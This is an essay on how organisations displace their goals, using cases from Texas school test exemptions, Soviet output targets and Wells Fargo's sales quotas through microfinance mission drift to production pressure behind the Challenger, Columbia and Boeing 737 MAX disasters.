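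By the mid-1990s, Texas rated all its schools partly on pass rates in a state exam, and schools could exempt some pupils with disabilities or limited English. Exempting a weak pupil raises the pass rate even if no pupil learns more. If 70 of 100 pupils pass, the rate is 70%, but if the school exempts ten of those who would have failed, it rises to 78% (70 of 90).

John Bohte and Kenneth Meier (2000), in *Goal Displacement*, compared test exemption rates across Texas school districts. They treated high rates as a form of organisational cheating, and found more of it in districts that had a harder job and fewer resources. This suggests that people cheat on a target partly because they cannot reach it honestly. But poor districts may also have more pupils who need an exemption, and outsiders can't easily tell those exemptions from cheating.

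*Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Julie Cullen and Randall Reback, 2006) examined when exemptions could change a Texas school's rating. Exemption rates responded to that incentive, which differences in pupils' needs would not easily explain. Cullen and Reback judged the manipulation moderate. Most schools were evidently not exempting weak pupils on a large scale, but a system that pushes even some schools to do so has a serious fault.

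### Soviet output targets

A well-known cartoon in *Krokodil*, the official Soviet satirical magazine, showed a factory that had met its nail target, which planners set by weight, with one gigantic nail. Writers sometimes repeat the story as history, but there seems to be no record of such a factory.

The joke exaggerated real practices. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making chandeliers as heavy as possible because their production targets were set in tons. The economist Alec Nove collected similar complaints from Soviet publications, including some about steel sheet made too thick for the same reason.

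Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) describes Soviet industry from the manager's point of view, drawing on interviews with people who had worked in it and later left the country. A manager's bonus depended heavily on whether his factory reached 100% of its plan, so falling slightly short could cost him a great deal. Factories therefore idled at the start of the month and rushed at the end, a practice known as storming. Managers also hid how much their factories could produce, because planners tended to respond to a good year by raising the next year's target. Émigrés had reasons to exaggerate the system's faults, but David Granick's 1954 study of industrial management, which relied mostly on published Soviet sources, described many of the same habits.

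Khrushchev had promised to overtake the United States in meat production per head, and Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Ryazan province, pledged that his province would triple its meat deliveries to the state in 1959. To keep the pledge, officials had dairy cows and breeding stock slaughtered and took animals from farm workers' private holdings. They also bought meat from neighbouring provinces with money meant for other things. In December Ryazan announced that it had delivered 150,000 tons, and Larionov became a Hero of Socialist Labour. In 1960, with the herds depleted, the province delivered about 30,000 tons, less than before the campaign. Larionov died that year, apparently by suicide.

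Officials in Ryazan slaughtered breeding cattle to meet a target due in December. Their superiors had praised the pledge and urged other provinces to copy it. Surrogation is a poor explanation of what the officials did, because none of them can have thought that killing breeding cattle would produce more meat in the long run.

Soviet arms factories also had output targets, but military inspectors worked inside them and could reject faulty weapons. Chandelier factories had no equally powerful customer, which is probably one reason the Soviet Union was much better at making tanks than furniture.

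### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, said it aimed to satisfy its customers' financial needs. Its executives believed that a customer who used many of its products was probably well served and would stay, so they counted products per household and aimed for eight, under the slogan "Eight is great". Branch staff who missed their sales quotas could lose their bonuses or their jobs. The bank's independent directors reported in April 2017 that regional leaders called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

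Some staff met their quotas by opening accounts that customers had not requested. They moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active, and made up email addresses to enrol customers in online banking. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published the bank's own estimates in a consent order in September 2016. Since 2011, employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and submitted 565,443 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. The counts are uncertain because the analysts worked from patterns in the data and did not ask each customer. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 people for improper sales practices.

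In 2016 the bank paid $185 million in penalties: $100 million to the Bureau, $50 million to Los Angeles and $35 million to the regulator of national banks. A wider review the next year, covering 2009 to 2016, raised the estimate to about 3.5 million accounts. In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It admitted that, from 2002 onwards, pressure to meet unrealistic goals had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent.

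Greed explains less of this than one might expect. The bank estimated in 2016 that the suspect accounts and cards had brought in only about $2.4 million in fees, and an account the customer doesn't know about is unlikely to earn much more. The quota was bad for shareholders as well as customers, although executives boasted to investors about the number of products per household, which may have helped the share price for a while.

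Executives could have stopped the gaming sooner. In a 2004 memo described in the directors' report, an internal investigator warned that cases of staff gaming their targets had grown from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680, and proposed that the bank consider reducing or dropping its sales goals. The bank went on dismissing employees and kept product sales goals in its branches until the autumn of 2016. This looks like priority inversion and not just bad luck in hiring, because the bank received clear warnings and chose the quota each time.

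Bill Tayler, one of the researchers behind the surrogation experiments, and Michael Harris use Wells Fargo as their main example in an article that the NZ Herald carried. I think surrogation explains only part of the case. A cashier who might lose her job over a quota doesn't have to confuse the quota with the goal, and the two-task model explains her behaviour. Surrogation more plausibly explains the executives' behaviour, since they may have sincerely believed that a rising number of accounts meant deepening relationships. But their money and reputations also depended on that number, so their sincerity is hard to establish.

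Harris and Tayler recommend basing pay on several measures, which fits the 2012 experiments. NC State's *Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy* notes that Wells Fargo now tracks various customer measures instead of a single standard. Using several measures complicates evaluation, and employees can game each one. Campbell still expected multiple indicators to help, though he noted that other researchers doubted it.

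### Policies that everyone follows to no effect

A measure can also become disconnected from its goal when nobody cheats. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy for show and ignores it. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy has little or no connection to its purpose.

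A university might require every laboratory worker to take an online safety course, hire staff to run it, and have auditors confirm each year that all of them have passed. If the accident rate stays the same, the policy has met its target without reducing accidents, and an inspector who looks only for broken rules will find nothing wrong.

Bromley and Powell thought such arrangements were becoming more common because governments and funders increasingly ask organisations to show that they follow approved procedures. Where results are slow or hard to observe, as in education and social work, a procedure is often the only thing an outsider can check. The organisation then hires specialists to run it, and they tend to propose more procedures. This is a plausible account of how it happens, but their article reviews other people's research and does not establish how common it is.

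A policy can be useless without means having displaced ends, because the university may not know that the course doesn't work. It is fair to say that means have displaced ends if someone compares laboratories with and without the course and finds no difference, and the university then keeps the course while cutting the money for fume cupboards.

### When measurement helps

Abandoning measurement also causes problems, because people neglect unmeasured goals. If nobody counts how long patients wait for an operation, a hospital can let them wait for a year without anyone having to explain it. Jerry Muller, a historian and one of the best-known critics of metrics, accepts this. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* quotes him as saying that the problem is "not metrics, but metric fixation".

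English hospitals provide a good test of the two-task model. From about 2000 the government set maximum waiting times for planned treatment, published each hospital's results, and put managers' jobs at risk if their hospitals missed the targets. Scotland had a similar health service but did not take this approach at the time. Carol Propper and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, found that waits fell in England relative to Scotland. They looked for the damage the model predicts, but found no sign that hospitals had diverted effort from less closely monitored care or that patients were less healthy when they left. Other English targets had worse results. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) reported that some ambulance services had altered their records to make late arrivals appear to fall just within the eight-minute limit.

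I suspect the main difference is how easily someone can improve the number without serving the goal. An ambulance service can do it by changing a figure in a log, and a bank employee can do it in a few minutes at a keyboard. A hospital can manipulate its waiting list up to a point, but the most dependable way to shorten it is to operate on the people waiting, which is what the target was meant to encourage.

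Rewards are also safer when the measured task supports the unmeasured one. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, the case for a bonus on basic skills gets stronger. Outside checks help too, as they did in Texarkana and in Soviet arms factories, but they cost money, and the inspectors need the power to reject bad work. When such checks are too expensive and the unmeasured part of the job is essential, an institution will often do better to pay a fixed wage, hire people who care about the work, and accept some slacking.

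## How does the need for money change what a mission-driven organisation does?

Even people who care about their work need a salary. A charity that teaches adults to read needs money for teachers and classrooms, and its pupils usually can't provide it. Its funders may want something slightly different from what the charity set out to do.

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) built a general theory on this, called resource dependence. Whoever supplies something an organisation cannot do without gains influence over its decisions. The influence is greater if the organisation needs the resource badly, if the supplier is free to withhold it, and if nobody else offers it. A charity that gets 80% of its income from one foundation has to take that foundation's wishes very seriously, while a charity with the same income from 10,000 small donors can annoy any one of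 them with little risk. The resource need not be money, as Selznick's account of the Tennessee Valley Authority and its political allies showed.

According to the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, Pfeffer and Salancik rejected the idea that organisations "have goals". They saw each organisation as a coalition of groups, some with much more say than others. If the groups that bring in scarce resources have the most say, a change of funding can change the goal the organisation actually pursues, even if every member still wants what they wanted before.

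*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) takes up the complaint that the theory has become little more than an appealing metaphor. The theory is easier to illustrate than to test, because a critic can find some funder who liked almost any controversial decision. A better test is to look for a decision that a funder wanted and that the organisation would otherwise have rejected.

Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson, two American political scientists, suggested in 1961 why leaders give way to financial pressure. They assumed that executives want above all to keep their organisation going, which depends on people contributing work and money. Some people contribute for material rewards, some for the pleasure of belonging, and some to advance a cause. If the leaders abandon the cause, people who came for it may leave, but those who came for a salary or an investment return may hardly notice.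 If Clark and Wilson were right, replacing donors with investors removes some of the people who would have objected to a change of purpose.

Funding can change an organisation in at least three ways:

- **Funders' demands.** A foundation refuses to renew a grant unless the charity drops its least successful pupils.
- **Hiring and promotion.** A charity that borrows from banks needs staff who can deal with banks. It recruits bankers, promotes the good ones, and in time has a management that thinks like a bank.
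- **Competition.** Five charities take commercial money and grow tenfold, while five others refuse it and close. The field now looks commercial, even though none of the survivors has changed its views.

### Lending to the poor

Microfinance lenders make very small loans to poor people. They are a useful case because many began with much the same mission and then took money from different sources. The economist Muhammad Yunus started lending to poor villagers in Bangladesh in 1976 and later founded Grameen Bank. His borrowers had no collateral, so he lent to small groups, mostly of women, whose members monitored one another's repayments.

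Microfinance lenders aimed to relieve poverty, and donors paid for much of their work, but there were far more poor people than donors could pay to help. In 1992 the Bolivian charity PRODEM turned its lending operation into a bank with shareholders, BancoSol, and others followed. *Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) cites a survey of 704 lenders, 41% of which still relied on donors to keep operating in 2006.

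Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado (2010) found that BancoSol hired both bankers and people with a background in social work, and that the two groups fought over how to run it. Caja Los Andes, another Bolivian lender, hired people with little work experience, trained them itself, and had much less trouble. New staff evidently bring priorities with them, but two banks are too few to show whose priorities usually win.

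### The Compartamos share offering

Compartamos, whose name means "let's share", began in 1990 as a Mexican charity lending mainly to poor women in rural areas. CGAP (2007), a donors' group that had helped fund it, reports that in 2000 the charity had 60,000 borrowers and moved its lending into a for-profit company so it could raise commercial money. By the end of 2006 the company had 616,000 borrowers.

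On 20 April 2007, shareholders in the Mexican microfinance bank Compartamos sold about 30% of their shares to the public for roughly $450 million. They had paid about $6 million for the whole company, so they had earned around 100% a year for eight years. Private shareholders took about a third of the proceeds. The rest went to a charity also called Compartamos, to the American non-profit ACCION, and to the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm.

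The profits came from high interest rates. In 2005 Compartamos earned interest equal to about 86% of its average loan balance, and borrowers paid a tax of about 15% on that interest, which brought their cost to about 99%. According to Salon (2007), the company raised its rates to survive Mexico's financial crisis in the mid-1990s and did not lower them afterwards. Small loans are expensive to make. The Star Tribune put the cost at around $152 a year per client on an average loan of $450, or about 34%. That figure may not be exactly comparable with the 2005 interest figure, but it is far lower.

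Other published rates for Compartamos are even higher, partly because people calculate them differently. The Center for Global Development showed that a later rate of about 79% rises to 91.8% with value-added tax, and to 148.4% with annual compounding as well. FinDev Gateway's *Microloan Sharks* (2008) compares a rate of over 100% at Compartamos with a world average of 31%, but this comparison means little unless both figures use the same method.

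Yunus was appalled and likened Compartamos to the moneylenders he had set out to replace. In *What Would Leland Stanford Do?*, Lewis (2007) asked why today's borrowers should pay more than necessary to attract capital for tomorrow's. Lewis, who ran a microfinance organisation, accepted that interest had to cover a lender's costs, but he objected to making poor borrowers also pay for investors' returns.

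The rates had been high for years before commercial fund managers bought most of the shares on offer in 2007, so the new investors did not cause them. Until then the charity, ACCION and the International Finance Corporation had together owned about 68% of the company. Owners with a development mission had therefore chosen these rates, or at least accepted them. Directors and managers owned another 24% and stood to gain personally, which may have made the choice easier.

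### The case for growing fast

In their defence, the owners argued that high profits let them reach more people. The company kept over 80% of its profits to fund new lending, and its return on shareholders' capital averaged 53% a year. If it reinvested 80% of that return, its capital would grow by about 42% a year, or roughly eightfold in six years. With a 20% return, its capital would grow by 16% a year, or about 2.4-fold in six years. If the number of borrowers grew at the same rate as capital, the 60,000 borrowers of 2000 would become about 490,000 after six years with the higher return and 146,000 with the lower one.

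The blog post *On the effects of for profit micro-lending (at Compartamos, Mexico)* (2014) adds that clients chose Compartamos over competitors with similar rates. CGAP agrees that very high rates were common among lenders to poor Mexicans, including non-profit lenders. It also calculates that the original grants came to only about $10 per active borrower by 2006.

This defence works better for the reinvested profits than for the share sale. MFTransparency's *What do IPOs bring to microfinance* points out that existing owners sold their own shares, so Compartamos received no new money to lend. The sale may have encouraged investors to put money into other lenders. Compartamos had also borrowed about $135 million through bonds and commercial loans, so charging its clients a lower interest rate might have slowed its growth less than the calculation above implies.

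### The crisis in Andhra Pradesh

Fast growth also caused trouble in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. SKS Microfinance, which began there as a charity in the late 1990s and later became a company, raised about $350 million by selling shares to the public in the summer of 2010. By then several lenders were competing for the same households. Many people had borrowed from more than one of them and also owed money to moneylenders and to savings groups that the state government supported.

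That autumn, newspapers reported suicides among borrowers and blamed harassment by loan collectors. In October the state government issued an emergency ordinance that restricted how lenders could make and collect loans. Some politicians urged borrowers to stop paying. Most did, and microfinance in the state largely collapsed.

People still disagree about how much the lenders were to blame. Indebted farmers in the state had been killing themselves before microfinance arrived, and the government backed a rival lending programme. But the Associated Press reported in 2012 that an investigation commissioned by SKS had linked its employees to several of the deaths. SKS disputed this.

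Competition probably explains more here than it does at Compartamos. A lender that turned away clients with too many debts would have lost business to one that didn't ask about debts. Craig McIntosh and Bruce Wydick described a related problem in 2005. A lender may use its profits on better-off clients to cover losses on the poorest, but if a competitor takes the better-off clients, the first lender can no longer afford to serve the poorest. Mersland and Strøm objected that this assumes a fixed number of customers, whereas the lenders they studied were adding clients at a rate of 44% a year. Their objection is fair for a growing market but less convincing for villages where several lenders were already pursuing the same households.

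The aftermath also partly supported the lenders' case. Emily Breza and Cynthia Kinnan (2021) studied other Indian states, where lenders with large losses in Andhra Pradesh had to cut back their lending. In the districts that lost more credit, wages and household spending fell. Microfinance had evidently done some good there, including for labourers who may never have borrowed.

### Testing for drift with loan size

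Researchers call an organisation's gradual move away from its mission "mission drift". In microfinance, they usually look for it in average loan size, because they assume that poorer people borrow less.

A profit-seeking lender has a reason to make bigger loans, because a small loan takes nearly as much work as a large one. Mersland and Strøm start from a model of a bank's profits. Without its terms for deposits and risk, it comes to

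*L* = (*p* + *c*) / *m*

where *L* is the average loan, *p* the profit per client, *c* the yearly cost of serving a client, and *m* the interest a lender earns on each dollar lent, minus what it pays for that dollar. With a margin of 30% and a cost of $60, a lender breaks even on an average loan of $200. If it wants a profit of $30 per client, the average has to rise to $300. But if it also halves its costs to $30, it can make that profit on loans of $200. Commercial lenders might therefore keep serving poor people if the search for profit makes them more efficient.

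Mersland and Strøm tested this using 1998–2008 data on 379 lenders in 74 countries. They found no drift in the industry as a whole. The average loan was 2.2% smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although income per head in developing countries nearly doubled over roughly the same period. Group lending became slightly more common, but the share of lenders with an explicit policy of favouring women fell by about a third from 2001.

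The comparison between lenders was less reassuring. Lenders with profit per client one standard deviation higher tended to have an average loan 0.54 standard deviations larger. The same difference in cost per client went with an average loan 0.85 standard deviations larger, so inefficiency seems to have mattered more than profit. The evidence on profit is also weaker, since the result was not statistically significant in one of the three methods used.

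The industry average could hide drift at individual lenders. Most lenders supplied only about four years of data, and they had volunteered for a rating, mainly to attract outside money. Mersland and Strøm acknowledge that the average may have fallen partly because lenders with smaller loans entered the sample later.

Later studies found more signs of drift. Bert D'Espallier, Marek Hudon and Ariane Szafarz (2013) compared lenders with and without subsidies. In Africa and Asia, unsubsidised lenders charged higher interest. In Eastern Europe and Central Asia their clients were less poor, and in Latin America they lent to fewer women. D'Espallier and other colleagues (2017) followed lenders that converted from charities into companies, and found that the average loan grew and interest rates fell after conversion. Borrowers who could still get loans may have benefited, but the poorest may have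 lost access.

Loan size is an imperfect guide to mission drift. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* explains that lenders keep first loans small out of caution, regardless of how much the client could repay. Suppose a lender gives 1,000 new clients $100 each, and the next year lends them $200 each while giving another 1,000 new clients $100 each. Its average loan rises from $100 to $150, although it has turned nobody away. Armendáriz and Szafarz, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Microfinance*, also distinguish drift from cases where a lender makes larger loans to richer clients to subsidise poorer ones.

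The measure can also miss real problems. Under the formula above, a lender can make more profit on the same small loan by raising its margin, which is how Compartamos made so much from loans of a few hundred dollars. And a household in Andhra Pradesh that owed $200 to each of four lenders would have looked like a $200 borrower to each of them.

### What would decide the question

The number of borrowers doesn't show whether a lender has kept to its mission either, because a lender can reach ten times as many people and treat each of them worse. It would help to know how poor clients were when they joined, both before and after the lender turned commercial, which household surveys can measure directly.

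If Compartamos charged high interest rates to expand, it should have cut them sharply once it could take deposits and raise capital easily. Ashta and Hudon's *To whom should we be fair?* reports that the controversy pushed its rates down. But the later rate of about 79% was not far below the 86% of 2005, even allowing for differences in how the two were calculated. The defence that high rates funded growth is therefore reasonably good for the years up to 2006 and weaker for the years after the sale.

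The most important evidence on what the loans did for borrowers is a randomised trial by Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2015), run as Compartamos expanded into new areas of Mexico, lending at about 110% a year. After about two years they surveyed over 16,000 households, comparing areas where Compartamos had offered loans with areas where it had not. They found no transformative effects on income, business or well-being, and no strong evidence that particular groups had suffered. These results count against the critics, who expected such rates to ruin people, but they also weaken the defenders' case, because reaching ten times as many borrowers relieves little poverty if the typical borrower gains little.

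### Answering to two masters

Researchers use the term "hybrid" for an organisation that pursues a social mission through business. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes two types. A differentiated hybrid keeps its commercial and social work apart, like a café that uses its profits to run a homeless shelter. An integrated hybrid does both through one activity, like a microfinance lender whose customers are the people it wants to help.

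The managers of a café that funds a shelter may neglect the shelter, because the café brings in the money. The managers of a lender that serves poor people can't neglect lending in that way, but they can charge more or look for richer customers, and from outside this looks like ordinary business success.

Ebrahim and colleagues identify two problems of accountability. First, a hybrid has to answer for both financial and social results, and profit is much easier to measure than relief from poverty. Second, it has to answer to groups with unequal power. Shareholders can usually vote out directors, while borrowers can at most switch to another lender, if there is one. They discuss new legal forms, such as the public benefit corporation, but give the governing board a central role in keeping attention on both aims.

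In 2007, the Compartamos owners with a development mission sold shares, reducing their combined stake from about 68% to roughly half. They could still press for lower interest rates, but had less power to insist on them. They had not lowered rates while they held a clear majority, so having mission-driven owners in control was not enough to protect borrowers. A board that wants to protect borrowers could commit in advance to passing on a fixed share of any cost savings through lower rates, and publish whether it has done so.

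## How does pressure to deliver override safety in hazardous work?

Production pressure is pressure to meet schedules, budgets or output targets in work that also has to be safe. The harm from putting output first is usually a slightly higher chance of an accident that may not happen for years. That is harder to see than the interest rate Compartamos charged its borrowers, which anyone could look up.

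### Rasmussen's model

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) described work as moving within three boundaries. These are the point where the company fails financially, the point where the workload is more than staff can bear, and the limit of safe operation. People keep making small changes to the way they do a job, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But managers also push for lower costs and staff look for easier methods, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the limit of safety.

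People can usually tell when they are running out of money or energy, but they often can't tell how close they are to an accident, because engineers protect hazardous systems with several defences and a breach of one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a chemical plant does a risky job 50 times a year, with two independent safeguards that each fail one time in 100. An accident requires both to fail, which should happen about once in 200 years. One safeguard takes an hour each time, so the staff start skipping it. This saves 50 hours a year but raises the expected accident rate to about one every two years. There is still a 60% chance that the first year will pass without an accident, in which case the manager will see 50 hours saved and no harm. A manager who keeps the safeguard pays for those hours and can't show that it prevented an accident.

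How far one department can safely go also depends on what other departments are doing. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions about the ship's design, the berths, the cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable. People in separate parts of the business made these decisions, each trying to save time or money, and none could easily see that the others were reducing the same safety margin.

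If he is right, preventing the last mistake before an accident may only postpone the accident, because another ordinary slip would cause it later. Safety campaigns can counter the drift, but only while they continue. The model is a picture without units, so it can't predict how fast a given company will drift. Hazardous organisations that kept their safety margins for years under strong cost pressure would be evidence against it.

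### The Challenger launch

NASA won support for the space shuttle in the 1970s partly by promising that it would fly often and cover much of its cost by carrying satellites. One early plan had a launch every week. The Presidential Commission led by William Rogers, which investigated the loss of Challenger, reported that nine flights in 1985 had strained the agency. NASA was still projecting that year that it would reach 24 flights a year by 1990. The Commission said managers "may have forgotten" that the shuttle was still experimental, in part because of its success so far (UPI, 1986).

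Two solid rocket boosters helped lift each shuttle. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. Its engineers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. But a test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring.

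Managers responded by working out how much burning a ring could survive. The Presidential Commission found that they raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable as more damage appeared. They once predicted that a ring would lose at most 0.090 inches and argued that it would still seal after losing 0.095, a margin of about 5%. In July 1985, after a seal had failed in one of the nozzle joints, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it for six flights in a row. That December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, proposed marking the problem as closed while he and his colleagues were still trying to solve it. He later told the Commission he had done so because he was asked to. Four days after his proposal, the company's project director asked NASA to close the problem.

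On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted temperatures well below freezing for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. On a conference call that evening, they recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled at the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

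Thiokol's team then left the call for half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend launching. Lund told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

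Nobody told the officials who made the final decision to launch that the engineers had objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January, and all seven people aboard died.

### Did the managers know what they were doing?

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, and that managers at Marshall tended to keep serious problems to themselves. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. Many people took it to mean that managers knowingly risked lives to stay on schedule.

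In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. She had expected to find misconduct. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’* quotes her as saying that, based on the Commission's report, NASA seemed to have "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after working through records that ran to more than 200,000 documents.

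Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. When a space shuttle booster came back damaged, engineers first treated the damage as a new danger. They then found a local cause and showed by tests and calculations that the joint could tolerate it. Most flights had no such damage, so it looked random. Each time the engineers accepted some damage, it became the standard for judging the next case. Worries about cost and schedule discouraged them from stopping flights long enough to learn more, and following every procedure reassured them that they were right. Their superiors oversaw a machine with 60 million parts and mostly relied on what the engineers told them.

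Each safe return was also only weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Even if the engineers were right, the chance of such a run was 79%, so the record could hardly show which group was right.

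If managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule, we would expect them to have tried to hide it, and punishing or replacing them should make a repeat less likely. If Vaughan is right, we would expect the records to show engineers and managers accepting the damage together, and new managers to make similar mistakes unless NASA also changes the goals and structures behind the decisions.

The years before 1986 fit Vaughan's account fairly well. In August 1985, for example, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on all the earlier cases of ring damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying, which suggests they were not hiding a danger. Her claim that nobody broke NASA's rules is easier to dispute. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, testified that the rules required critical problems to reach him, and that the 1985 reviews had bypassed his office. Mulloy replied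 that no launch rule covered joint temperature, and that he therefore had nothing to report.

Vaughan's account explains the final evening less well, because the engineers recognised the danger and said so. She points out that their charts contained errors, that NASA's culture required numbers, and that only one of the engineers left the call expecting a catastrophe. But the managers asked for rigorous proof that the launch was unsafe and accepted much weaker evidence that it was safe. Pressure to launch explains that difference better than a general respect for data does.

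### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle seventeen years after Challenger, although it had replaced managers and redesigned the joint after the first accident. The Presidential Commission had also told NASA to set a flight rate that matched its resources, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* describes how the agency reduced the number of launches it needed.

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the foam had made a hole in the wing's front edge, which let in hot gas during re-entry.

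The shuttle's specifications did not allow debris to hit it. Yet the Board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Because all of those shuttles had returned, managers came to see foam damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters on Atlantis. Managers had classified earlier losses from that spot as in-flight anomalies, which they had to resolve before flying again. This time they asked for a study instead, and two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, took off before it was due.

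The Board linked this decision to a deadline. The International Space Station was billions of dollars over budget, and the White House and Congress had more or less put NASA on probation. To show that it could keep its promises, NASA committed to launching Node 2, a module to which European and Japanese laboratories would attach, on 19 February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Grounding the shuttles to deal with the foam problem could have delayed that launch, and the Board found that managers worried about the foam strike on Columbia mostly because it might delay later launches.

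Engineers tried to find out how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Their computer model relied on tests with pieces hundreds of times smaller, so they wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The Board identified three separate requests for images. The head of the mission management team asked who needed the pictures, heard of no formal requirement, and ended the effort without consulting the engineers who were analysing the damage. The engineers needed the pictures to learn how bad the damage was, but they could not show that the pictures were essential without already knowing that. Much like the engineers at Thiokol, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The Board later judged that a rescue by Atlantis would have been risky but feasible if NASA had discovered the hole early enough.

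Vaughan predicted that new managers would make similar mistakes, and they did. The Board's report repeatedly compares Columbia with Challenger, but this supports her account less than it seems to, because she largely wrote the chapter that draws the comparison, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history. Someone who thinks managers deliberately weigh safety against schedule could also argue that they made the same calculation again because schedule pressure had returned.

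The missing images are better evidence for her view. A manager who suspected a hole in the wing had good reason to look for it, if only because losing a shuttle would wreck the Node 2 schedule. The decision not to look makes sense if managers sincerely believed that foam was harmless. The deadline may have made that belief more comfortable, but it's hard to measure how much.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

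In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular aircraft. Boeing was considering a new design to compete with it. But in July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus planes, and the following month Boeing launched the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft that first flew in 1967.

Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted their pilots to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives found in a September 2020 report that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Avoiding that training was a reasonable aim, since aircraft that handle alike are easier to fly safely. It became a problem when it started to affect what Boeing told regulators and pilots.

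The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. In 2016 engineers extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

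The House committee and the US Justice Department documented several things that Boeing failed to pass on:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, and it did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the test.
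- In 2013 Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification and training work. They proposed describing it to outsiders as part of an existing system.
- In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, discovered that MCAS now worked at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided on training did not learn of this, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Other FAA officials, who dealt with the aircraft's design, did know about the change.

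On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesian investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a failure while Boeing worked on new software. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

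In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual prosecutors charged, in March 2022. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then accepted a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion, without a conviction. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request, though he wrote that he did not think the dismissal served the public interest. Some of the victims' families asked an appeals court to overturn it.

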